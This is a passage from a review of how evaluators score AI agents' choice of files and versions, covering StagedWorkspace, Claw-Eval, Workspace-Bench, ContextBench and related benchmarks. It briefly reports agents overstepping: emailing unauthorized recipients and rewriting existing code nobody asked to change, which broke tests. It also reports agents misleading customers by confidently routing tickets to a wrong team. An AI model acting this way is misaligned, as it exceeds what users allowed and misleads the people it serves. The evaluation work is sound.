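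Searches create the opposite problem, because a small amount of text can be counted as a whole document. A search for "travel" might return the title of travel_policy.docx but not the rule about contractors. The "touched" measure would still give full credit, since it requires only one distinctive line. Smyth and colleagues chose that lenient standard to avoid accusing agents unfairly, but they report that 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *StagedWorkspace*, ran into the same problem while building a search tool for agents. In early versions, agents often read one page that the search had found and then answered as if they had seen the whole document. An evaluator can deal with this by marking the required lines as well as the required files. In the travel policy, the required line is the sentence that excludes contractor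 travel.

A check that relies on file names fails when the agent copies or renames a file. If the agent copies budget_v2.xlsx to working/budget.xlsx and reads the copy, a search of the log for reads of "budget_v2" finds nothing. Comparing hashes identifies an exact copy, but not a plain-text conversion of the spreadsheet, because the bytes differ. The evaluator then has to follow the chain of reads and writes. Cui and colleagues tested part of such a chain, in which a script wrote a file, another command renamed it, and an unrelated program later read it under the new name. Their monitor attaches its mark to the file itself rather than to the name, and it reconstructed the chain in all 30 runs of every configuration. The application's own log lacked the later steps. The scenario was scripted in advance, so the result shows that the method works but is little evidence of how it copes with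 a messy folder.

Exact copies cause a different problem for the line-matching method, because if two files are identical, neither has a unique line. Smyth and colleagues leave such files out of the count, which is harmless when the files are interchangeable.

Logs are most misleading when an agent searches an outdated text extract. Searching spreadsheets and PDFs directly is awkward, so many systems convert them to text in advance and search the text. Suppose a system extracts the text of budget_v3.xlsx on Monday, when the file lists Research at 190,000. On Tuesday, the finance office corrects the figure to 200,000 and approves the file. An agent that searches on Wednesday still gets 190,000. The log shows a result from budget_v3.xlsx, which is the right file, and the agent reports that result accurately, but the figure is wrong. Unless somebody recorded which state of the file the extract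 came from, an evaluator would probably blame the model for misreading the file.

### StagedWorkspace: tying every view to a file's contents

StagedWorkspace is a workspace for agents that tries to prevent this mismatch. At any moment t it gives the agent three views:

- Wₜ, the current native files, meaning the actual spreadsheets, documents and PDFs
- Cₜ, the parsed records, meaning searchable text extracted from those files
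- Δₜ, the list of changes between the starting workspace W₀ and Wₜ

Each parsed record includes the path of its source file and the hash the file had at extraction. The record is current if that hash matches the hash of the file now at that path, and stale otherwise.

Suppose the user asks the agent to change Research from 200,000 to 210,000 in budget_v3.xlsx before summarising it. At the start the hashes match, so a search returns 200,000 with the label "current". The agent then edits the native spreadsheet. The harness scans the hashes after each batch of edits, finds that only budget_v3.xlsx has changed, and immediately marks its parsed record as stale. It then extracts that file's text again in the background, leaving the other records unchanged. A search made before the extraction finishes may still return 200,000, but with a warning that the source has changed. Afterwards, the search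 returns 210,000 with the label "current". Before submitting, the agent can open the list of changes, which shows the edited cell and would also show an accidental edit elsewhere.

The system keeps the change history and the retrieval log after the run, so an evaluator can work out which contents each search result came from. An extract is "stale" here only if it is older than its file, which hashes can show. A draft of the travel budget is stale if a later draft has replaced it, and hashes can't show that. The parsed record of budget_v2.xlsx is therefore current because it matches the file, even though v3 has replaced v2. An agent in this workspace can still copy the whole summary from the abandoned draft without using a stale extract.

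Hua and colleagues tested the design by removing parts of it. They compared runs that had both native files and parsed search with runs that had only one of the two, keeping the model, instructions, grader and limit on tool calls the same. They used the 133 Treasury questions of OfficeQA Pro, with about 697 PDFs to search, and 452 consulting, investment banking and law tasks from APEX-Agents, with folders averaging 166 files. The OfficeQA figures are percentages of questions answered correctly, and the APEX figures are average rubric scores out of 100.

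| Benchmark and model | Both views | Native files only | Parsed search only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA Pro, GPT-5.4 | 64.7 | 52.6 | 58.6 |
| OfficeQA Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 57.8 | 47.7 | 53.8 |
| OfficeQA Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9 | 55.6 | 54.9 |
| APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash | 47.8 | 43.8 | 43.1 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.4 Mini | 44.3 | 40.3 | 38.8 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.1 | 41.1 | 32.9 |

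Agents scored highest with both views every time. On OfficeQA, the advantage over native files alone was statistically significant for all three models, which makes sense for a task that is mostly about finding the right table in a large archive. On APEX, the significant advantage was over parsed search alone, because agents often have to calculate with or edit the original spreadsheets. The advantage over native files alone was smaller and not significant. In a separate test on 57 file-editing tasks, scores were higher when agents could see the list of changes than when it was hidden, by 2.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 8.5 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 3.8 for GPT-5.4 Nano, but the sample is small.

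These experiments test an interface and don't provide a process score. The graders saw only final answers and delivered files, so the results don't show how often an agent used the right version. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of stale marking, because both groups with parsed search had it switched on. On OfficeQA the agents edit no files, so there was almost nothing to mark as stale.

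In discussing the limits of their graders, Hua and colleagues conclude that a rubric based only on outcomes shows whether an answer passed, but not whether the agent went wrong in finding, reading or editing its sources. To recover some of this information, they read and coded logs by hand, an analysis they describe as illustrative. They propose that future benchmarks label intermediate steps directly, including whether the agent used the correct version of a source and read the correct part.

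### Claw-Eval: separate records and who reads them

Claw-Eval builds its scores from several of these records at once. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, assembled 300 tasks with 2,159 criteria, about seven per task. The tasks range from office workflows to video analysis and professional consultations. Each run produces three separate bodies of evidence:

- an execution trace of the agent's tool calls and their results, which the harness stores outside the agent's sandbox
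- audit logs in which simulated services, such as email and scheduling, record the requests they receive
- a snapshot of the workspace after the agent has stopped, including the files it produced

The grading scripts and reference answers enter the sandbox only after the run ends, so the agent can't find them. Of the three channels, only the trace can show that an agent read a local file. The audit logs cover requests to services, and the snapshot contains only what the run left behind.

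Ye and colleagues compared their grading method, which combines programmed rules with a judge model, with a judge model alone. Both looked for safety violations, such as emailing someone the user hadn't authorized, and failures to recover from errors. Across more than 2,000 runs by five models, the judge alone missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the combined method found (44%) and 15 of the 118 recovery failures (13%). Two people then reviewed the disputed cases without knowing which method had flagged them. They agreed with the combined method on all 12 safety cases and 13 of the 15 recovery cases.

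The paper misleadingly describes this as evidence against "trajectory-opaque" grading. The judge had the full transcript, including every tool call, and the source code of the grading program. It lacked only the audit logs and the snapshots. When Ye and colleagues also gave it the audit logs, it missed the same 12 safety violations, missed one more recovery failure and raised two false alarms. The extra evidence had no measurable benefit, so the advantage came from having a program apply the rules. In a larger check across all 14 models, the judge with only the transcript missed 37 of 96 safety violations. None of these comparisons included a judge given only the final result, so they don't show how much access to the trajectory improves grading.

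A program should check file-use criteria such as "a line found only in approval.eml reached the model before the agent wrote the summary". A judge given the complete log is likely to be less reliable, and judges also make other errors when they read records.

Ye and colleagues also examined why agents failed. They read 100 failed runs and drew up a list of causes, then used a model to assign a main cause to each of the 648 combinations of model and office-workflow task in which all three attempts had failed. The most common cause, at 21.9%, was acting on an assumption without reading the data supplied. Choosing the wrong tool accounted for only 2.5%. The analysis covers only failures, so it leaves out agents that skipped the data and still passed.

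## Scoring which files the agent used

An evaluator with a trustworthy list of the files an agent used can compare it with the list of required files, which in the travel case are budget_v3.xlsx, approval.eml and travel_policy.docx. Suppose an agent reads only budget_v2.xlsx and approval.eml before writing the summary. Precision is the share of the files it used that were required, which is 1/2. Recall is the share of the required files that it used, which is 1/3.

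Either number is easy to push up on its own. An agent that opens one obviously relevant file gets perfect precision, and an agent that opens the whole folder gets perfect recall. Evaluators therefore often combine the two in an F1 score, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An equivalent formula is easier to use by hand:

F1 = 2 × matches ÷ (files used + files required)

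The agent above gets 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 3), or 0.40.

F1 penalizes a missed file and an unnecessary file equally, which is rarely right for office work. An agent that reads v3 and the approval but skips the policy scores 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 0.80. An agent that reads all three required files and also looks through the two old drafts scores lower, at 2 × 3 ÷ (5 + 3), or 0.75, even though it was more careful.

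### Adding the arrows

A file dependency graph also records where the contents of each file should end up. The reference graph for the travel task has four nodes (v3, the approval, the policy and the summary) and three arrows, or edges, one from each required file to the summary. The evaluator builds a second graph from the agent's run and compares the two, with one F1 score for the nodes and another for the edges.

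The agent that read v2 and the approval has three nodes in its graph, counting the summary. Two of them match the reference, so its node F1 is 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 4), or 0.57. One of its two arrows matches, so its edge F1 is 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 3), or 0.40. The table gives the scores for this agent and five others, assuming that every file an agent read is a source of the summary.

| Files opened | Where the figures came from | Node F1 | Edge F1 |
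|---|---|---|---|
| v3, approval, policy | v3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All five | v3 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| All five | v2 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| v3 only | v3 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| v2, approval | v2 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| None | Made up | 0.40 | 0 |

Of the two agents that copied from v2, the one that opened all five files scores much higher than the one that opened two, although both summaries contain the same stale figures. It also scores higher than the agent that opened only v3, whose summary is correct, and the same as an agent that read all the drafts, compared them and picked the right one. If the evaluator drew an arrow only where a file had supplied something, the agent that opened everything and copied from v2 would have a single arrow, from v2 to the summary, and an edge F1 of 0. Most of the value of an edge score therefore depends on evidence that the agent used the files it opened.

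The last row shows that node F1 gives an agent credit for writing any summary at all. In a graph this small, the summary node is worth 0.40.

In this example, every arrow points to the same summary, so the arrows show nothing that a list of source files would not. If every read counts as a source, edge F1 always equals the F1 for the source files. Arrows add information when a task has several outputs or intermediate files. Suppose the agent must also write a notice to contractors, based only on the policy. If it uses the policy for the notice but not for the summary, it gets every node right but misses the arrow from the policy to the summary, so its edge F1 is 0.86.

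Opening every file gives an agent a very low F1 in a large workspace, but not in a small folder. If an agent opens n files that include all k required ones, its F1 is 2k ÷ (n + k). With five required files in a workspace of 4,000, opening everything scores about 0.002. But an agent that finds the right subfolder and opens all 15 files in it would still score 0.50 without choosing among them.

### Workspace-Bench: graphs for 388 office tasks

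Workspace-Bench applies this method to larger folders. Tang and colleagues built five simulated workspaces, each for a different job. Three belong to managers (of operations, logistics and products), one to a researcher and one to a backend developer. The workspaces hold 20,476 files of 74 types, 11,020 of them in the largest. Agents generated the folder trees, including redundant and ambiguously named folders. A crawler then filled them with public documents, and language models wrote related emails, notes and reports. Domain experts reviewed the results for plausibility.

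The team distilled a questionnaire about real workflows into 154 scenarios, from which 25 annotators wrote 388 tasks. The instructions deliberately leave the agent to work out which files matter. For each task, an annotator identified the inputs, produced a reference output, wrote the criteria and drew a dependency graph of the minimal set of files an agent must access or use. Experts cross-checked the work, which took more than three hours per task. The average task has 4.7 files and 5.1 arrows, so at least some graphs are more complicated than several sources feeding one output.

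Each task also carries labels for the skills it requires. The examples on the right are from the travel case.

| Skill | Share of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace exploration | 67.5% | Find the folder with the budgets |
| Using task-supporting files | 61.3% | Read the travel policy |
| Using result-providing files | 54.4% | Take the figures from v3 |
| Understanding how contents relate | 43.8% | Connect the email to the budget it approves |
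| Understanding different file types | 36.1% | Combine a spreadsheet, an email and a document |
| Lineage tracing | 35.1% | Tell v2, v3 and "final" apart |

Of the 7,399 criteria, 54.8% are result criteria, which test whether the output is correct and complete. Another 25.0% are foundation criteria, which cover details such as file names, formats and locations. The remaining 20.2% are process criteria, which test whether the agent worked soundly. The main score is the share of all criteria met, and the graph scores are separate.

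Process therefore has little effect on the main score. *WorkSurface-Bench* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 339 process criteria among the 1,850 in Workspace-Bench-Lite, the 100-task subset used for most published results. An agent that failed all 339 but met every other criterion would score 81.7%, slightly above the 80.7% human experts scored.

### What the agents scored

The paper's headline figures are inconsistent. The figures here come from the version whose abstract reports 28 combinations of four harnesses and seven models. The average score was 43.3%, and the best, 61.0%, came from the model GLM-5.1 in the DeepAgent harness. Other passages describe 15 combinations with an average of 45.1%. Both averages can be reproduced from the paper's detailed table, since the 15 combinations exclude the Codex harness and two models, Qwen-3.6-Plus and Grok-4.3. However, the conclusion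 gives the best result as nearly 70%, which is far above any score in the table and may be left over from another draft.

No combination met every criterion on more than 16 of the 100 tasks. The experts' 80.7% isn't a purely human score, because they were allowed to use agents as assistants.

Averaged over all 28 combinations in the table, agents met 51.4% of the criteria on easy tasks, 46.0% on medium ones and 35.7% on hard ones, though the leading combination scored about 60% at every level. Tang and colleagues also compared skills by the share of tasks on which an agent met at least 70% of the criteria. Most agents scored lowest or near lowest on lineage tracing and understanding different file types. This finding overlaps with the drop on hard tasks, because one of the paper's definitions of a hard task is that it needs those two skills. A low score on lineage tasks also doesn't show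 that agents chose the wrong version, because each task has many criteria and an agent can fail them for reasons unrelated to versions.

Agents generally scored much higher on node F1 than on edge F1, and both graph scores tended to rise with the main score. Some agents did well on both graph scores but badly on the criteria. Tang and colleagues attribute this mostly to poor use of the files the agents had found.

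Liang and colleagues support that explanation with a more controlled test. They turned the Lite workspaces into 1,151 short questions, each of which needs documents, tables, the file dependency graph or some combination of these. In one setting, agents received only the tools for the kinds of source that each question needed. Their F1 for choosing the right kinds was 98.7 to 99.8 out of 100, as expected when there was little else to choose. But their evidence score, the share of the required files, tables and graph entries that they accessed, was only 66.7 to 78.5, and their answer score was 56.1 to 75.3.

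So picking the right kind of source was far from enough. What went wrong after that is less clear. Every model missed a fair amount of the evidence, which must account for some of the wrong answers, but the averages don't show how often an agent had everything it needed and still answered wrongly. Liang and colleagues note that their evidence score measures access and doesn't prove correct use.

Newer models have raised the main score. In June 2026, ByteDance's *Seed2.1* page listed 58.7 for GPT-5.5, 55.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 32.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August, Qwen, Alibaba's model team, listed 68.7 for Claude Fable 5, 67.7 for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 66.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 65.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither list specifies the harness or the judge, so the scores may not be comparable with each other or with those in the paper. The harness matters a lot on this benchmark. Grok-4.3 scored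 36.9 with Codex and 13.8 with DeepAgent in Tang and colleagues' table.

None of these newer figures is a graph score. The Workspace-Bench project site lists the share of criteria met as its main public metric and doesn't list node or edge F1. ByteDance's *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026) describes the benchmark as a test of finding information, understanding context and producing results, so a rise from 59 to 69 could come from any of the three. Workspace-Bench's *Evaluation Guide* explains that the benchmark's software marks a task as "passed" as long as the agent produced output files. The separate criteria assess the quality of those files.

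### How far to trust the graph scores

Tang and colleagues get the agent's graph by giving a judge model, Seed-2.0-Lite, a summary of the run's trajectory and asking it to extract the files and arrows. They publish the judge's instructions, so readers can see what the scores measure.

The instructions let the judge include any file that the trajectory shows the agent viewing, listing, referring to or changing, so a folder listing is enough for a file to count as a node. In the travel case, an agent that listed the folder, opened only v2 and copied from it could get the same node F1 of 0.80 as an agent that opened all five files. In a workspace with thousands of files, a long listing should sharply lower precision by adding many unneeded names, unless the judge leaves them out. It might do so because it also has the reference graph and must match its file names to the names there, which could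 draw its attention to the required files.

Showing the judge the reference graph is risky. Under the instructions, the judge may use it to name files and as a guide to possible arrows, but may not copy it. Seeing the graph can still influence the judge, especially when the log is ambiguous, and would probably make agents look better than they were. It would be safer to have the judge extract the graph without seeing the reference, then match the file names with a program.

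The instructions allow an arrow only if the log shows the agent reading the source and writing the output, or an unbroken chain of file operations between them. If several inputs went into one output and the log doesn't link a particular input to a particular write, the judge should leave the arrows out. Office agents often work this way, reading several documents and then writing one, so a careful travel agent could read all three required files, write a correct summary, and get a node F1 of 1.00 but an edge F1 of 0.

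Node F1 was well above edge F1, which Tang and colleagues take as a sign that agents find it harder to understand the relations between files than to identify the relevant ones. They may be right, but lenient rules for nodes and strict rules for arrows would produce a gap even if agents understood the relations perfectly, and so would the free credit for the output node.

The paper is also inconsistent about what the judge receives when it marks the process criteria. According to the main text, the judge receives the agent's trajectory along with the input files, the output files and the criteria. The judge's printed instructions mention only the inputs and outputs, and they tell it to fail a criterion if it can't find enough evidence. A judge given only those files would have to fail "The agent opened approval.eml before it wrote the summary" for every agent, or guess from the output. The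 criteria could work as intended if the judge did receive the trajectory, but the paper doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

It also doesn't report how often the judge agrees with people, on either the criteria or the graphs, so small differences in node or edge F1 are weak evidence of a real difference between agents.

### Few recorded process errors

Tang and colleagues sorted the failed criteria into five types of error. Most were missing content or faulty reasoning, and few were process errors, meaning flaws in the agent's trajectory. They conclude that current models already carry out basic workflows well.

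That conclusion is too generous for file use. Each failed criterion gets one main type, and using a wrong file usually causes a visible error that belongs under a different type. If an agent ignores the travel policy and leaves out an exclusion, the judge would probably label the failure missing content. If it copies the Research figure of 180,000 from the old draft, the judge sees a wrong number and may well call it faulty reasoning. Because the label describes only the visible error, someone would have to trace it back through the log to find the cause.

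The analysis starts from failures, so it leaves out runs in which the agent used the wrong file and still met the criteria. Process criteria also make up less than a fifth of the total in the Lite set, so there were fewer of them to fail. If the judge didn't see the trajectory, it could hardly have recognized a flaw in it. The result does suggest that agents rarely failed a criterion because of an obvious breach of procedure, such as skipping a step that the task named.

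### ContextBench: which code an agent read

Coding agents face the same problem in a repository, where fixing a bug may require reading functions in several files. *ContextBench*, from February 2026, has 1,136 bug-fixing and similar tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. For each task, people marked the code needed to solve it, on average about four files and 460 lines.

The annotators started from a known correct patch and traced the code it depended on, such as the functions it called. To test whether that code was sufficient, they gave GPT-5 only that code from the repository and ran several attempts, typically five. If at least one attempt passed the official tests, the selection counted as sufficient, and a second annotator removed anything redundant. If every attempt failed, two more annotators made their own selections independently, and the three agreed on a final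 one. Some selections therefore rest on the annotators' agreement, without a passing patch from GPT-5. That seems reasonable, since the model can fail a hard task even when it has the right code.

Workspace-Bench describes no comparable test, but an office version would be easy to run. An evaluator could give a model only the three required travel files and check whether it writes a correct summary. Removing files one at a time to see which are necessary would be a mistake, because the travel policy changes nothing in this year's summary and the test would wrongly mark it as unnecessary. People have to decide whether a supporting document is required.

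ContextBench measures precision and recall for files, for blocks such as functions and classes, and for individual lines. The table shows results for four models, all run in a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent on a subset of 500 tasks. "Solved" is the share of tasks solved on the first attempt.

| Model | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
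| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 36.4% |

These models are no longer current, but the comparison between levels is still useful. About 70% of the files GPT-5 read were relevant, but only 30% of the lines were, because it tended to read long stretches of the right files. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 59% of the required files but only 31% of the required lines. An evaluator who scored only files would miss most of that shortfall.

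In the paper's results, Devstral 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had higher precision than recall at every level. This contradicts the abstract's claim that models consistently favour recall over precision.

The F1 scores were probably not all calculated the same way. In most rows, F1 is lower than the value calculated from the average precision and recall, as happens when an evaluator calculates F1 for each task and then averages. But the line-level F1 for a harness called Agentless, 0.376, exactly matches the value calculated from the averages. It is also the highest line-level score among the five harnesses tested. Evaluators should report which method they used, because the choice can change a ranking.

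ContextBench also reports a "usage drop", which measures how much of the code an agent retrieved went unused in its final patch. It was 0.18 for GPT-5, 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for Devstral 2. The two models with the larger drops also solved the fewest tasks. The paper suggests that losing track of relevant code explains their low success rates, which is plausible but hard to establish from four models. The measure also appears to rely on each agent's own list of essential code. If so, code that an agent used but left off its list would be counted as unused.

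### Does a minimal set punish good work?

With a minimal reference set, an agent loses precision whenever it reads anything outside the set, even if doing so was harmless or sensible. It loses both precision and recall when it gets the right information from a source the annotator didn't list.

Evidence from coding agents supports the complaint about extra reading. In the table above, the models rank in the same order by file recall as by tasks solved. Ranking them by file precision nearly reverses that order, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 last. ContextBench also compared five harnesses running GPT-5. Prometheus solved the most tasks (51.2%) but had the lowest file precision (0.34), while mini-SWE-agent solved 47.2% with a precision of 0.71. These results cover only eight combinations of model and harness, and some of the differences are small, but nothing here suggests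 that reading a few extra files did much harm.

Liang and colleagues came closer to testing this directly. They told agents which kinds of source a question needed, then gave some agents all the tools and others only the relevant ones. Removing the irrelevant tools raised all four models' scores for choosing sources. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answer score also rose, from 65.7 to 70.7, but GPT-5.5's fell from 68.1 to 61.9. The changes in the other two models' answer scores were too small to be sure of. Choosing sources more precisely evidently doesn't guarantee better answers, and may make them worse.

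Although reading takes time and money, precision isn't a very good measure of cost, so evaluators who care about cost should report it directly. In ContextBench, Devstral 2 read far fewer lines per task than GPT-5 and had higher line precision, but it cost twice as much ($0.91 against $0.45) because it made many more separate requests.

Some extra reading is harmful, such as opening a file of passwords or salaries unrelated to the task. F1 also handles this badly, because it gives such a file the same small penalty as an old draft.

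ContextBench provides some evidence that different solutions to the same bug usually depend on nearly the same code. For each of 82 tasks, the paper traces the code needed for two different patches that both passed the tests. On average, 95% of the code needed for either patch was needed for both. However, the paper describes the paired patches as semantically equivalent, so the sample leaves out solutions that take a really different approach. There is also less reason to expect such agreement in an office folder, where the same figure may be in a spreadsheet, a PDF copy, an email and the minutes of a meeting. The method also needs a patch to start from. If a user asks a coding agent to explain how the login system works, there is no patch to trace, and several sets of files may support an equally good explanation.

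### Better ways to mark file choice

The simplest remedy is to give recall more weight. F2, a common variant of F1, does this:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

The agent that read the three required travel files and two old drafts now scores 0.88, and the agent that skipped the policy scores 0.71, which is the right order. But an agent that opened everything and copied from v2 also scores 0.88. Any change that reduces the penalty for extra reading also raises the scores of agents that open everything, so the evaluator has to check separately which file supplied the figures.

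Another remedy is to sort files into more than two groups, which removes the need to measure precision. In the travel case, v3, the approval and the policy are required. The two old drafts are optional, so the agent can read them without penalty but should not take any figures from them. A file of salaries would be off limits, and opening it would count as a violation however good the rest of the run was.

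For alternative sources, the evaluator can accept several complete sets of files and score the agent against whichever fits best. The number of sets grows quickly, though. If three pieces of information each have two possible sources, there are already eight. It is easier to list what the agent needs to know and then the acceptable sources for each item:

| What the agent needs | Acceptable sources |
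|---|---|
| The approved department figures | budget_v3.xlsx, or a PDF copy of it |
| Proof that v3 is the approved version | approval.eml, or the minutes of the meeting that approved it |
| The rules on what to exclude | travel_policy.docx |

Recall is then the share of these needs that the agent met. An agent that used the PDF, the minutes and the policy would score 1/3 against the original list of files, but would get a full score of 1 by this measure.

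*GraphForge* (2026), which builds simulated workspaces for training agents, links sources to individual criteria. Each node in its graph records a file, the fact the file provides and its role in the task. Each criterion then names the files that support it, so the judge knows where to look. The agent sees none of this. *GraphForge* treats the graph as provisional and requires that every claim in it can be recovered from the original files, which guards against mistakes in the graph. For the travel budget, the criterion "The summary gives Research as 200,000" would name budget_v3.xlsx. To score file use, the evaluator would still have to check that the relevant line of that file had reached the model.

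No annotator will think of every acceptable source in advance. The best place to look for missing ones is in runs that produced a correct result without using a required file. A person can read the logs of those runs and decide whether the agent found a legitimate alternative, which should be added to the list of acceptable sources, or guessed right.

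## Scoring which version of a file the agent used

To list budget_v3.xlsx as the acceptable source for the travel figures, the evaluator must already know which version is right. The file name, modification date, content and formal approval can all help identify it, but they can point to different versions.

In the travel folder, budget_final.xlsx has the most convincing name, but it is an abandoned draft. If a colleague opened it yesterday to copy its layout and saved it on closing, it would also have the latest modification date. The content doesn't identify the right file either, because budget_v2.xlsx looks as complete as budget_v3.xlsx. Only approval.eml shows which budget was approved, and the instruction was to summarise the approved one. If the user had asked for the department heads' first proposals, an early draft might have been the right file.

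### What makes a version the right one

A workable definition of the right version is the one in force for the task's purpose and date, according to whoever has the authority to decide. Hua and colleagues use the hashes in StagedWorkspace only to check that extracts match their files, so the hashes can't establish which version is right.

The date matters because a replaced document remains the right source for questions about the time before its replacement. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) builds test items on this point from published internet standards, which regularly replace one another. An answer that cites the old standard is right only for dates before the replacement. Some items use newer standards that amend part of an older one but leave it in force. Similarly, if a memo raised the hotel limit in travel_policy.docx, the agent would need both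 documents.

The authoritative version is harder to identify, and even the official folder can be out of date. *Why iCloud Fails* (2026) describes an audit of 72 files before a folder of supposed duplicates was deleted. In one case, the stray copy was the newest version of a 50-page document and the official location held an older one. Another 59 files could not be checked, mostly because the cloud service had removed them from the disk or the system denied access.

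Two parts of an organisation can also disagree about which policy is in force. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial firm whose compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores. A person still had to approve the new policy before it could enter the agent's document store, and in the meantime the agent kept requiring the check. Internal auditors concluded that the agent was acting on a superseded policy, but that policy was the only one the firm had cleared for it to use. Scoring this as a bad choice of version by the agent would be unfair, because the firm's process had withheld the right one.

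### What to write down before scoring

An evaluator should settle these questions before looking at any runs, because afterwards it is easy to justify whatever the agent did.

| To settle in advance | Answer for the travel task |
|---|---|
| Which files are versions of the same thing | The three budgets |
| Which one is right, and on what date | budget_v3.xlsx, on the day of the task |
| What evidence of this the agent can find | approval.eml |
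| What sets the versions apart | The department figures, and the total in budget_final.xlsx |
| What the agent may do with the others | Compare them, but take no figures from them |
| What to do if the evidence is missing or contradictory | Ask the user, or deliver the summary with a clear warning |

Software can help with the first row. *GVD* (Sediqin and Thoppanahalli, 2026) describes a system that sorts documents into families of versions, then compares the documents' rules to tell duplicates, contradictions and refinements apart. It reached an F1 of 0.97 for sorting 120 company documents into families. But the newest version in a family isn't necessarily the one in force.

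Mistakes in these notes can carry over into the scores. Shah and colleagues gave judge models a question, an answer that cited a replaced standard, and summaries of the old and new standards. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 faults from these texts alone, but only one when it also received a record that omitted the replacement and listed the old standard as in force.

Asking the user, the last row of the table, is correct when the available evidence doesn't settle which version is right, the difference would affect the result, and someone is available to answer. If approval.eml were missing, the travel task would meet the first two conditions. When the email is in the folder, asking which budget is approved wastes the user's time and should lower the score. A test needs both variants, because if the email were always missing, an agent could get a perfect score by always asking.

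*CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating company agents, specifies the expected behaviour for each kind of conflict. In one scenario, a personnel agent finds an outdated leave policy, a remembered exception for a different employee and a stricter local rule. The agent should apply the current policy and the local rule without asking, and refer only the exception request to a person.

A simpler rule is to reward any agent that reports a conflict. In an example from *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a memo puts an event on 28 October and a website notice moves it to 29 October. An answer of 28 October scores 0, and an answer that reports both dates scores 1. This rule works well when the sources have equal standing. Here, though, the notice explicitly reschedules the event, so an evaluator could also reasonably accept 29 October alone, and should decide in advance whether to do so.

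Agents often don't ask when they should. In *Context2Agent Bench*, Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026) have a "builder" model turn a company's documents into a customer-support agent, which then handles test tickets. In one experiment, they deleted the clause that named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. The only remaining hint was a retired note naming a team called Eng Platform. The correct action was to leave the team field alone or hand the ticket to a person. The agents from six of the seven builders failed every one of these tickets, sending them to Eng Platform and assuring the customer that this was the right place.

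In a companion test, Devanathan and colleagues added drafts and archived pages that contradicted the current rules, and accuracy did not fall. The pages had visible dates or labels, and the collection was small enough for the builders to read in full. So old versions led these agents into errors only when the current version was missing.

### Giving each version its own value

Tang and colleagues report low scores on lineage-tracing tasks in Workspace-Bench, which leaves open whether the agents took the wrong version. An evaluator can find out by making the result reveal its source:

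1. Pick a fact that the result has to include, such as the Research figure.
2. Give it a different value in every version, and check that none of these values appears in any other file.
3. Write an instruction that requires the fact without naming a file.
4. Run the task several times, and sort the results into those with the right version's value, those with an old version's value, and those with neither.

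The travel folder needs one change for this test. The Research figure is 180,000 in v2 and 200,000 in v3, but budget_final.xlsx contains only a total, so the evaluator would have to add a different Research figure to that file, such as 165,000. The share of results with an old value estimates q, the rate of stale-version use in the earlier pass-rate formula.

Scoring outdated values separately from other errors is useful because the two need different fixes. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) makes this distinction for 892 facts that changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. A standard similarity search over all the stored statements ranked an outdated statement first for 53% of the test questions and a statement about the wrong fact first for less than 1%. An overall error rate of 54% would not have shown that nearly all the errors were outdated statements about the right fact.

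Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, use the same design for code. They built 40 small Python projects, each with an instruction file that coding agents load at the start of a session. The file prescribed one convention, such as printing messages to the screen, while all the existing code used another, such as writing them to a log. Each project asked for a new feature that required four or five choices between conventions like these. A script classified each choice as matching the file, the code or neither. Each convention appeared in the file in some projects and in the code in others, so a model's own preferences did not favour either source.

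Without further guidance, 90.1% of the choices matched the instruction file and 4.2% matched the code. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to fit the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those. Xu and Wu repeated the runs with one added sentence telling the agent to follow the existing code where it conflicted with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose to 91.4%.

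This is strong evidence about which source the agents followed, but weaker evidence that they chose wrongly. Xu and Wu stipulate that the file is out of date, but a team that had just decided to move from logging to printing would have an identical folder and would want the agent to follow the file in new code. The added sentence identifies which source has authority, as approval.eml does in the travel case. The rewrites are easier to fault, since nobody asked for them and they broke working software.

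A distinctive value is good evidence of a source only if the agent couldn't have found it anywhere else. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which asks questions about scanned financial records, found 13 passing attempts whose figures came from outside the archive, for example from a statute or a second copy of a volume. In four more, the figures appeared in no tool output. An evaluator should therefore also check the log.

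A scoring program that searches the summary for "180,000" would wrongly fail an agent that wrote "Research is 200,000, up from 180,000 in the draft". An agent can also take Sales from one version and Research from another, so it is safer to give every figure in every version its own value. The method can't show whether an agent read supporting documents such as the travel policy. The versions also have to contain conflicting figures, which may make an agent more careful, so the test could underestimate how often it uses a stale file that resembles the current one.

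### Changing one file and running the task again

A correct value doesn't show why the agent chose that version. An agent that always picks the highest version number will report 200,000 for Research without reading the approval. To expose it, the evaluator can change one file and see whether the agent responds:

1. Save the starting folder, the instruction, and the settings of the model and harness, so that every run begins in the same way.
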